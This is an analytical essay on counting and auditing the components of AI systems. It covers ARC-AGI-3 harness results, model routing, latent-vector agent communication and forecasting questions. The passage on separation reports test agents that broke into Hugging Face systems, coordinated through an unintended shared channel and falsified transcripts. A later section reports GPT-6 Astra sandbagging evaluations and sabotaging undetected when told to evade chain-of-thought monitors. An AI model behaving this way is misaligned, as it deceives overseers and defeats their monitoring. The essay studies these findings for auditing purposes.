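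In September 2026 the organisation that runs the test, ARC Prize, published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and the total cost, given here to the nearest $1,000, at each level of reasoning effort:

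| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
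| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 points at the low one. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses.

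Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and the harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness while keeping Astra at maximum effort then raised it to 98.6%.

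Performance in this test therefore depended on both the model and the harness. Astra could learn the games, but much of that ability was useless while the harness kept discarding what Astra had worked out. Better memory did not produce the same result for every model. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a harness might matter more or less in open-ended work.

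The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter each have four parts at this level of detail. The Standard harness consists of the model, an interface to the game, the notes and a rule for dropping old text. The Provider Adapter keeps the model and the interface, but replaces the notes with retained reasoning and the rule for dropping old text with a routine for summarising it. These two replacements produced a large gain in performance.

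The better parts were also harder to inspect. In the Standard harness, Astra kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand, which ARC Prize could study. In the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that passed from one request to the next. Shah had expected an opaque channel to beat a transparent one, and here it did. But the opacity is partly a commercial choice, because OpenAI could show outsiders more of the reasoning.

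In a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against the screen. This resembles, on a small scale, the service in Drexler's model that develops new services. A rule that includes only parts the developer could choose counts the environment where the code runs but not the four programs. The programs are still worth recording separately, because people can read and test them, and because a model that writes its own tools may need fewer from its developer.

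Adding parts to a system does not always raise its score. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entry for an early prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition had its best run with all the extra machinery its author had built switched off. Likewise, in the HotpotQA experiment, tools alone outscored all five components together. By contrast, Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, against 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if they cover the same games.

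### Cost and speed

Reasoning models gave developers a new reason to use more than one model, because long reasoning is expensive. Schiestle and Imbrie quote Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who suggested that spending 15 cents on a query instead of 1 cent could improve a model's results as much as spending $10 billion on training instead of $1 billion. The $9 billion saved would cover the extra 14 cents on about 64 billion queries. The money would last longer if developers sent only hard questions to the expensive model.

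The arithmetic is simple. Let c be the cost of the cheap model, C the cost of the expensive one, and s the share of requests that the cheap model handles. With a router that costs r per request, the average cost is

r + sc + (1 − s)C.

In one of Gravara and colleagues' tests, a small model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, and models that could solve the rest cost up to 100 times as much. If the small model costs 1 per problem and the large model costs 100, a perfect router that cost nothing would bring the average down to 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 100 ≈ 23. If the router recognised only half of the easy problems, the average would be about 61, so most of the saving depends on how well the router judges difficulty.

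Gravara and colleagues built three compound systems and compared them with single models. They report that the compound systems cut latency (the time a user waits) by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%, with accuracy close to that of the single models.

| System | Accuracy | Latency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in drone video | −3.3 points | −60% | −71% |
| Answering questions from documents | −2.5 points | −21% | −27% |
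| School mathematics | −4 points | −41% | −43% |

The largest savings come from the drone system, which contains no language model. A small network on the drone processes every frame, a large one in the cloud processes some of them, and ordinary code merges the results. The system's accuracy was 25.5%, more than a tenth below the 28.8% that the large network achieved alone.

In the question-answering system, a router chose between a small local model and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Routing alone scored 87.6, which was 6.1 points below GPT-4o-mini by itself. Adding a retriever raised the score to 91.2. Gravara and colleagues report a 27% saving both with and without the retriever, but also report that retrieving five passages raised the cost by 42%. If the system cost 27% less than GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, then with retrieval it would cost 0.73 × 1.42 ≈ 1.04 times as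 much as GPT-4o-mini, which is no saving. At least one of these percentages must refer to some other comparison.

The mathematics system used only one small language model and took a vote among its answers. A single answer was right 72% of the time, a vote among four answers 80%, and a vote among eight 84%, the same as GPT-4o-mini. With 16 answers, accuracy fell to 83% and the time doubled, because common mistakes began to win the vote. Since both language systems compete with models from 2024, their savings may not carry over to a product that starts from a newer and cheaper single model.

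The question-answering tests also show that parts added to save money can depend on each other. Retrieving five passages gave the best accuracy when the router sent only the safest questions to the small model, but 15 worked best when it sent most questions there. Engineers who tuned the retriever first and the router afterwards would end up with the wrong setting for one of them.

Extra parts don't have to add much delay. Prasad reports that, when all the models were ready, combining several of them added 45 to 80 milliseconds to the slowest one's time, less than 2% of a response that takes five to eight seconds. Calling the same models one after another had added 1.5 to 3 seconds. Salesforce also cut the cost of one service by 30% to 40% by switching off idle servers, so the saving doesn't show that several models are cheaper than one.

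### One agent or a team

Developers who divide a task among agents mainly hope to save time. OpenAI's parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro each take a part of the task, and users can follow their progress and open each agent's finished part. If a report needs four searches of ten minutes each, four agents could finish them in ten minutes instead of 40. But if each search depends on what the previous one found, dividing the work saves no time. The gain depends on whether the task splits into independent subtasks, the point on which Ngo disagreed with Drexler.

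A team can also check work more thoroughly. Lee and colleagues describe research on writing code in which a single model reviewer often missed errors, and combining reviews from several models caught more.

The case for a single agent is that, with a long memory, it can keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol played badly when it lost its earlier reasoning between moves, and an agent that takes over a task from another may be in a similar position, because it receives a short message instead of everything the first agent considered. OneGen has a related advantage, since a single model does not have to represent the same question twice. Neither result directly compares one agent with a team, so they support the argument only by analogy.

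Some developers let software decide how a system is structured. Of the 26 methods that Lee and colleagues review for improving compound systems automatically, 13 keep the structure fixed and 13 can change it, in some cases by adding or removing parts. If a product is built with a method that can change its structure, a yearly series may have to give its part count as a range.

### A table of products

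Public documents give enough detail for only a few dated counts, and most of those are minimums. The table lists trained models in a separate column. Each row covers one product or one way of using it, because the total for "ChatGPT" depends on the plan and the setting.

| Date | Product and use | Trained models | Other documented parts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT, voice | 3 | None listed | Safety checks |
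| 2024 | ChatGPT, voice | 1 | None listed | Full list of safety checks |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT, text, free plan | 5, including the router | Tools, without a number | Safety checks |
| December 2025 | ChatGPT, text, free plan | At least 1 | None listed | Fallback models, tools and safety checks |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | 1 to 4 | 26 to 30 replaceable parts, including the main model | Whether its models share weights |
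| 2026 | Salesforce agents | At least 3 | Planner, tool selector, document search, code interpreter, database tool | Models across the whole platform |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT, voice | At least 2 | Plugins | Safety checks |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT, text, free plan | 1 | Plugins | Number of plugins and safety checks |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT, text, $200 plan | 3, including a fallback | Plugins, parallel agents | Number of plugins and safety checks |
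| 2023 to 2026 | Chat products of other developers | – | – | No dated counts |

The free text plan is the only use of ChatGPT here that can be compared over time on the same plan and task. The number of trained models it used fell from five to one in 14 months. Two of the original five served only people who had reached their limits, and by October 2026 everyday text chats on the free plan were unlimited. Part of the fall therefore reflects a change in what OpenAI could afford to offer rather than in how it builds AI.

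The other columns probably moved the opposite way, since OpenAI added plugins and connections to outside services throughout autumn 2026, but there is no full list from 2023 or 2025 to compare them with. OpenAI overwrites its help pages when it updates them, so anyone who wants to track later years has to save copies of the same pages on fixed dates.

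## What a component count tells an auditor

An auditor checks a developer's claims about an AI system on behalf of people who can't do so themselves. The number of components affects what the auditor can test separately. Suppose a catering company handles orders with a three-part system. A summariser shortens each customer's email to 50 words, an order writer turns the summary into a list of dishes, and a checker compares the list with the summary before the kitchen sees it. A single network could instead turn the email directly into a list of dishes. Even if both systems made the same number of mistakes, an auditor could learn much more about the one with three parts.

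### What separate parts allow

The auditor can run the summariser alone on 500 emails, including unusual ones, and ask people to judge the results. The auditor can also read what passes between the parts to find where an error arose. Suppose a guest with a nut allergy is served nuts. If the summary mentions the allergy, the order writer made the mistake and the checker missed it. If it doesn't, the summariser left the allergy out.

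The same approach works for longer chains. In a chain of 30 parts, the auditor first checks the message halfway along. If that message is correct, the fault is in the later half, and otherwise it is in the earlier half. Each check halves the number of parts that could be at fault, so five checks are enough to find the faulty one. This assumes that only one part failed and that the auditor can recognise a correct message.

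Separate parts also reduce re-testing after an update. In the earlier design with a planner and five independent tools, an auditor has to re-test only two of the six parts when one tool changes, while in the design with a shared memory, any change means re-testing all six. Propagation cost is therefore a rough estimate of how much re-testing an average update needs. Retraining a single network can shift all its weights, so the auditor can't assume that any earlier result still holds.

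All these benefits depend on whether people can understand how the system is divided. A system of many black boxes may be easier to understand than one large one, because the connections show what each box receives and returns. But if nobody can read the connections or say what the boxes do, the system may be little easier to interpret than a single network. Developers can deliberately design parts that people understand. Such parts may also arise without deliberate design if networks tend to divide the world into the same concepts people use, as the natural abstraction hypothesis proposes.

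The components that failed the legibility test deserve most of an auditor's time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that it is easy to audit whatever is most legible instead of whatever matters most for risk. With a coding agent, an auditor who did this would write a thorough report on the permission rules and a short paragraph on the main model.

### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

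Suppose the catering company's testers judged summaries by whether they kept the customer's main request, and tested the order writer on summaries that always listed allergies. Both parts passed. Then a customer asks for lunch for 40 people and adds in the last line that one guest can't eat nuts. The summary keeps the date, the number of guests and the budget, but omits the allergy. The order writer produces a list of dishes that includes nuts, and the checker confirms that the list fits the summary. Every part has done what its documentation describes, but the guest is served nuts because the order writer relied on summaries to list allergies and nobody had required the summariser to include them.

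Brundage and colleagues call this kind of problem "safe components, unsafe assembly". One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but contributes to harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities can be low-risk in a product with strong controls. Testing components individually can therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

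The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |

If each combination took an hour to examine, an auditor would need about 54 eight-hour days to examine every pair in a system of 30 parts, and about two working years to examine every group of three. Small failure rates also add up. If a product needs all ten of its parts to work, and each part fails independently on 1% of requests, the product succeeds on about 90% of requests. With 30 such parts, it succeeds on about 74%.

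But auditors don't need a separate run for every pair. Suppose each of three parts, A, B and C, can receive either ordinary or unusual input. Four runs are enough: one with only ordinary input, one with unusual input for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C. Together they cover all four combinations of ordinary and unusual input for every pair. By a standard result in combinatorics, eight well-chosen runs do the same for 30 parts.

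The saving in runs has two limits. None of the four runs gives unusual input to all three parts at once, so a failure that needs all three would go undetected. When a run with 30 parts fails, any of 435 pairs might be responsible, so the auditor still has to find the cause. The number of pairs is therefore a better guide to how much work diagnosis will take than to how many runs are needed.

Weak coupling helps more. A planner with 29 independent tools has only 29 direct links, so an auditor who trusts the diagram can examine those and skip the other 406 pairs of parts. This is safe only if the diagram shows every way the parts can affect each other.

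### Separation that existed only in the design

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outside researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the records. The test was meant to isolate each agent, so a diagram of it would have shown many agents with no links between them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service that nobody had intended for this purpose. It also found that the agents had worked together to reach milestones that none could have reached alone.

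An audit that tested each agent separately and relied on the design for the rest would have missed this. Auditors therefore have to test the claim that the agents are separate. One simple method is to give one agent a made-up word that appears nowhere else and check whether any other agent uses it. If one does, there is a route between them, but if none does, there may still be a route that the agents didn't need during the test. The auditor should therefore also look for services, files and accounts that the supposedly separate parts share.

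The messages were in text that people could read, but there were too many for the investigators to read them all. At a minute each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 29 working weeks. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The records were not fully trustworthy either, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

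An AI reader is one more component, and it needs its own tests. If it shares a base model with the agents whose messages it reads, it may miss the same problems they do.

### Text and vectors

Most systems with several language-model agents pass text between them. For example, a planner writes a plan and a critic comments on it. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 works on alternatives to passing text, Liu (2026) points out that the text also serves as an audit log, although its main purpose is to pass on the work.

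Passing text between models takes time, though, and loses some information. The sending model has to write its message one token at a time, and the receiving model then has to process all of it. According to Liu, a token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the list of numbers inside the model used to choose that token can hold more than 40,000. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because much of that capacity may hold nothing useful and a message can contain many tokens. But the internal numbers can include alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was, which a short message often omits.

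Some researchers have therefore let agents exchange internal numbers directly. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu et al., 2025) describes LatentMAS, in which four agents work in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. All four are the same language model with different instructions, and only the solver writes text. As a model reads, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, so that it can refer back to earlier tokens without reprocessing them. The planner feeds its final layer's output back in as its next input for a set number of steps, and the system then places the planner's stored keys and values in front of the critic's own.

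Zou and colleagues report that this made the system about four times as fast as the version that used text, and that it wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens. They also report accuracy up to 14.6% higher, but the average gain over text for agents working in turn was 2.8%, and a mid-sized model did slightly worse on one set of easy science questions. The main reasons to switch are therefore speed and cost.

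Such a change would not alter the component count or the system diagram, which would still show four agents and three arrows, but the auditor would lose all the intermediate messages. In the catering system, nobody could check whether the summary mentioned the allergy. During the debate over Drexler's services model, critics had imagined a similar change, in which a developer in a hurry would stop asking the planning service for plans that people could read and have it write directly for the machine that carries them out.

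The messages can also grow as they pass from agent to agent. In the four-agent system of *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), each agent adds its own keys and values to those it received and passes them all on. An auditor who wants to know what the critic added would have to separate it from what the planner had already sent.

For now, agents can exchange vectors most easily when they are copies of one model. Different models store information differently, so *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains a conversion step between them. This adds a component that people cannot read. An agent that accepts only one model's vectors is also harder to replace than one that accepts plain text, so vectors tend to increase coupling as well as hide the messages from people.

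Liu concludes that vectors suit agents that work closely together, share a format and need to respond quickly, as long as users don't have to see the messages. Text suits work that needs human oversight or crosses between organisations. In practice, researchers have mostly settled on vectors for intermediate steps and text for final answers and explanations. An audit of the final answers alone would then miss the messages the agents sent each other.

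### Checking a message that nobody can read

An auditor who cannot read a message can still test whether the receiver uses it by replacing it with another one. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) did this with LatentMAS in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*. They gave the sending agent a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up signal word, and asked the receiving agent which name went with a particular word. The receiver could not know the answer without the message.

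With the right message, the main model tested answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a message based on an irrelevant list, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing among four names would give. With the message meant for another question, it got only 11% to 12% right. The receiver was clearly using the sender's message, since it gave the other question's answer about 64% of the time, which pushed its accuracy below chance.

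The result differed on standard tests of school mathematics and science, where the receiver could work out the answers alone. In the Qwen3 models, using another question's message changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points, a threshold Cheng and colleagues took from the average gain reported for LatentMAS. On medical questions, blanking out the message lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but sending the wrong message lowered it by only 0.4. An auditor who had only removed the message would have concluded that the agents were exchanging important medical information, when most of the benefit came from receiving any well-formed message.

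*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) separates the same two effects. In one test of school mathematics with a small model, adding the message lowered accuracy by one point overall. A message from another question lowered it by 6.17 points, and the content about the actual question raised it by 5.17. In a larger model, both effects changed direction. These figures come from only 100 questions for the small model and 60 for the larger one. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is more reliable because it comes from five rounds of 500 questions, and it shows a much smaller effect of content on the same mathematics test. Both studies show that an auditor can't tell from a product's overall score how much its parts depend on each other's messages.

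Replacing messages shows whether their content matters, but not what the content is. To learn that, an auditor needs some kind of translator. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one for the activity inside language models. As Anthropic explains, one model describes a vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The idea is that if a model can rebuild the vector from the description, the description must contain most of the vector's information.

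*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four translators that Anthropic had released. The descriptions were informative enough that an AI judge could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time from a description alone. But the text the model had read either contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

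This can happen because training rewards any words that help rebuild the vector, true or not. A wrong name that resembles the right one may still help. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilt vectors improved. Their own version of the training, which gives the translator richer feedback, kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the rise in unsupported claims.

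Their measure may be too harsh, because it compares each claim with the text rather than with what the model was computing, and a model can represent something the text never mentions, as the "spider" example showed. Even so, an auditor could use these descriptions to decide where to look, but not as a record of what one agent told another. The translators also describe only the activity for one token at one layer, while a LatentMAS message contains keys and values for every token in every layer.

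A more limited check is whether anyone altered a message in transit. With text, an auditor can see what changed by comparing what one agent sent with what the other received. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark for stored keys and values, a hidden pattern that breaks if someone modifies them. This protects against tampering between agents, but the sender may still have produced a bad message.

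### Reasoning text that reveals less

Readable text is useful to an auditor only if it reflects what the model is doing. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The model's system card calls the decline "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

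OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra concealed messages inside ordinary-looking text. These are all OpenAI's own evaluations, and the unfavourable results are more credible than the favourable ones because the company had little to gain from publishing them.

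Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more of its work before writing anything. Several outside experts feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of the steps in a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

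None of this would change a component count. Astra is one trained model, as Sol was, and its chain of thought goes through the same channel. To track legibility over the years, an auditor would therefore have to repeat the same tests with the same monitor on each new model and record how often the monitor catches a planted fault.

### What rules and proposals examine

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is an essential component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models have duties covering the model, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them for large-scale risks. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, the duties cover the whole system. The provider must document how the system's software components feed into each other, which is close to a component inventory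 with a map of dependencies. The provider must also repeat the formal assessment after a substantial modification, though for many uses it does the assessment itself.

A change to the harness alone, like the one that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, doesn't fit clearly on either side of this division. Whether such a change counts as a substantial modification depends on the intended use and on what the provider had already assessed.

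California's SB 53 relies more on the company. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new frontier models when they release them. Brundage and colleagues compared SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In their judgement, all three fully cover information security. The EU code also fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, which the state laws cover only partly. It partly covers social effects such as emotional dependence on AI, which the state laws don't cover at all. These ratings measure coverage by kind of risk, so they don't show whether anyone has to examine the links between components.

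Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, products, computing hardware and decision-making. They give several reasons why a correct finding about one system can mislead. A developer has many systems, and an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product the auditor saw. The developer can also change a product after the audit without changing the model itself, by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. Even if the product is secure, thieves may be able to copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server and run them without the product's safeguards.

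They therefore propose that each audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A component list would make this practical. An auditor could record the versions of the catering system's three parts in each finding about it, and when the summariser was replaced, only the findings that depended on the old one would lapse. Without the list, the auditor has to choose between cancelling every finding after each update and trusting the developer's view of which updates matter.

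The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest to be the best current practice and recommend that the most advanced developers reach the second soon. They consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The levels matter for component counts because a developer's list of parts is only as reliable as the developer. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and most assessments examined a model only once. Evaluators with that access cannot replace a part, read an internal message or confirm that the list is complete.

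According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced it. This is the same diagnostic problem as the missing allergy on a much larger scale, and solving it depends on whether the developer kept the messages between parts.

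### How audits would change with modularity

The table compares three directions in which systems could develop.

| System | Main tests | After an update | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many legible parts with readable links | Each part, the links between them, hidden routes and the whole product | Re-test the parts that the change can reach | Component list and message logs |
| Many parts that exchange vectors | The whole product, with replaced and removed messages | Re-test every part that receives the changed vectors | Model weights and the means to intervene in a running system |
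| One network | The whole product on many kinds of input, and circuits where researchers can find them | Re-test everything | Model weights and training records |

Separate parts could greatly reduce the work of auditing a product again after a change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor has 100 days to examine a planner with nine independent tools. Testing takes two days for each of the ten parts and three days for each of the nine links, or 47 days in total. That leaves 53 days to test the whole product and search for hidden routes. If the developer then replaces one tool, the auditor spends two days on the tool, three on its link to the planner and perhaps ten on the whole product, or 15 days instead of 100. The saving would be much smaller if the developer replaced the planner, because all nine links would need new tests.

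An auditor of a single network spends all 100 days on the whole product and has to repeat much of that work after each retraining. But the auditor doesn't have to check interactions between separately built parts or contact a long list of suppliers. Developers may also update a single large network less often than they change filters, tools and instructions. If a product with many parts changes every week, an auditor can't keep up with 15 days of re-testing per change, so automatic tests would have to cover most updates.

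A system with many parts that exchange vectors would be the hardest to audit. Its parts could interact in hundreds of ways, and the auditor could not trace a fault by reading the messages between them. A yearly count that rose from ten parts to 30 could describe either this system or one whose parts exchange only clear text. To distinguish them, an auditor can ask the developer to list every link between parts, with its format, whether it keeps a log, and who has tested that people can understand what passes through it.

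## Writing a forecasting question that can be resolved

"Will AI systems be more modular in 2030?" is too vague to resolve, because two people could study the same systems that year and give opposite answers. To resolve a question, someone has to compare its terms with the facts on a set date and declare the result. The terms are clear enough if people who made opposite forecasts would accept the same result.

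### Predictions that nobody could check

In 2019, participants in an online discussion of Drexler's services model asked for its boldest predictions about the next ten years, meaning events that the model made fairly likely and rival views made unlikely. Such predictions were hard to find. One participant considered the prediction that data would stay important, but doubted that anyone would call it bold, since people with rival views probably expected the same.

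Another participant guessed how two views differed on whether AI research would shift away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade. The guess was 15% for Drexler and 25% for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers saw more need for fundamental insights. Even if both guesses were accurate, the outcome would settle little. Take someone who thinks the two views equally likely to be right. If no shift happens by 2029, that person's confidence in Drexler's view should rise only to

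0.85/(0.85 + 0.75) ≈ 53%.

A shift would raise confidence in MIRI's view to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) = 62.5%, but on these guesses both sides thought a shift unlikely.

The most carefully worded proposal concerned difficult jobs, such as lawyer and accountant. A job would count as automatable once a public AI service let an equally skilled person do it just as well in under a quarter of the time, or let someone with little skill do it about as fast as a specialist. The proposer claimed that over 75% of the listed jobs would be automatable within 75% of the time until a single superhuman system arrived. The proposer used a proportion so that the claim would not depend on how fast AI progressed, but this leaves the deadline unknown. It would be 2034 if the superhuman system arrived in 2039, but 2028 if it arrived in 2031. The claim can therefore fail only after the system has arrived, which may be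 long after the ten years are over.

Participants also disagreed about results they already had. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had taken AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence for his view that general components can quickly produce many narrow skills. The economist Robin Hanson had replied that only success across a broad set of skills would be informative. One participant thought AlphaFold might have impressed Yudkowsky more if it had one or two modules, and said it actually had four or five, or eight or nine, depending on how you count. People betting on that number would have ended up arguing about how to count the modules.

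### The wager on attention

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, came closer to a checkable question with a wager that falls due on 1 January 2027. It concerns the Transformer, a network design in which attention sets how much weight each token gives to others. The proposition, as quoted in *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money market on the wager, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results in most benchmarked language tasks on that date.

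The date is exact, but the proposition does not list the benchmarks or define "Transformer-like". Traders asked whether mixtures of experts count, and one relayed Rush's answer, which was basically yes if the experts are Transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as combining attention with state space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of looking back at each token. If a hybrid held most of the records on 1 January, Frankle and Rush could agree on every score and still disagree about who had won.

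The wager was still open in autumn 2026. On a Metaculus question on the same matter, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), the forecast rose from 90% with 16 forecasters in February 2025 to 98% with 19 in November. The Manifold market was at only 64% in April 2026. The wording doesn't explain the gap, since the Metaculus question leaves out "-like" and so covers a slightly narrower class of models, which should make its probability lower. Neither figure comes from a large crowd. The higher one looks closer to the truth, particularly if GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, as Fortune reported, because a looped Transformer still relies on attention.

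Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* replaces "Transformer-like" with a test of whether attention layers pass most of the information between tokens. The market, which stood at 44% in February 2026, is easier to resolve in principle, but someone still has to measure how much information those layers pass. A hybrid with 30 state-space layers and ten attention layers fails if the judge counts layers, but it may pass if the attention layers carry most of the information. The definition also accepts linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, and some researchers regard state-space layers as a special case of linear attention.

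These markets may be the closest existing forecasts to component counts, but they are about a model's architecture, not its number of parts. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* concerns whether that model will be Transformer-like, and stood at 63%. It defines the architecture at length, but its author will choose the most capable model by "sole judgement". This guarantees an answer, but forecasters have to predict the author's opinion as well as the state of AI.

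A bet on economic growth shows how terms can be written more clearly. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people stake $60,000 against $240,000 from two others that real output per person in the United States will grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The fast-growth side profits on average if the chance of this exceeds 60/(60 + 240) = 20%. The terms measure growth from the previous peak. Otherwise, a fall from 100 to 85 followed by a recovery to 98 would count as growth of 15%, even though output was still below where it started. A question about component counts also needs to measure from the previous peak, because a product that drops five parts in one release and restores them in the next has no more parts than before.

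### Hanson's index of architectures

In *AI Architecture*, Hanson proposed a different way to record change. Researchers would define an uninformed prior, which gives each possible AI architecture a probability that does not depend on which designs have worked. They would then look up the probability of each notable new system and see how these probabilities changed over the years. These data could help people forecast how often new architectures appear and how large the jumps between them are.

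One way to build such a prior is to make a design's probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to describe it, so that designs with shorter descriptions are more probable. Suppose one year's best design takes 300 bits and the next year's takes 320. The later design is then 2^20, or about a million, times less probable. This is a sensible way to treat copies, because 60 identical layers take little more space to describe than one layer and the number 60, while 60 different layers take far more.

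The length is hard to use in practice because it depends on the language of the description. Suppose only the later design uses attention, and 60 of its 320 bits explain what attention is. In a language with a five-bit word for attention, the design takes 265 bits and looks more probable than the earlier one. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the language in advance, but future inventions would then tend to look improbable because the language had no words for them. Developers of closed models also publish too little about their designs for anyone else to work out a length.

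Hanson suggested a similar prior for parameter settings. One of his readers objected that training the same network twice gives very different values for almost all its weights, so the value of any single weight means nothing. That objection doesn't apply to architectures, which engineers choose. Hanson also wanted to record other noteworthy facts about each system, and a component count could be one of them.

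### Choices to fix before the question opens

The writer first has to choose whether the question is about the product, the designed architecture or the learned structure. If the code is public, anyone can count the product's parts. A question about learned structure, such as whether the circuit for a given task will shrink in the next Llama model, requires an experiment, so it should specify who will run the experiment and which method they will use.

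The writer must also state whether the question covers a fixed task or the hardest tasks of the year, since the number of parts can fall for every old task while rising for the newest one. For a fixed task, the writer can keep the same test throughout. For the hardest tasks, nobody can name the best system in advance, so the question needs a rule for choosing it, such as the top score on a stated test, and a substitute test in case the first becomes too easy.

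The terms also have to specify the unit to count, such as replaceable parts for open code or trained models for a closed product. They should name the plan, the settings and an exact date, and require saved copies of the relevant pages.

Good terms for a forecasting question allow for companies renaming things. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* uses the revenue that the chip company Nvidia reports under "Data Center", and its terms still cover the same items if Nvidia renames that category or moves them elsewhere. A question about OpenAI's plugins could likewise define them by what they do, so that it still applies if OpenAI renames them.

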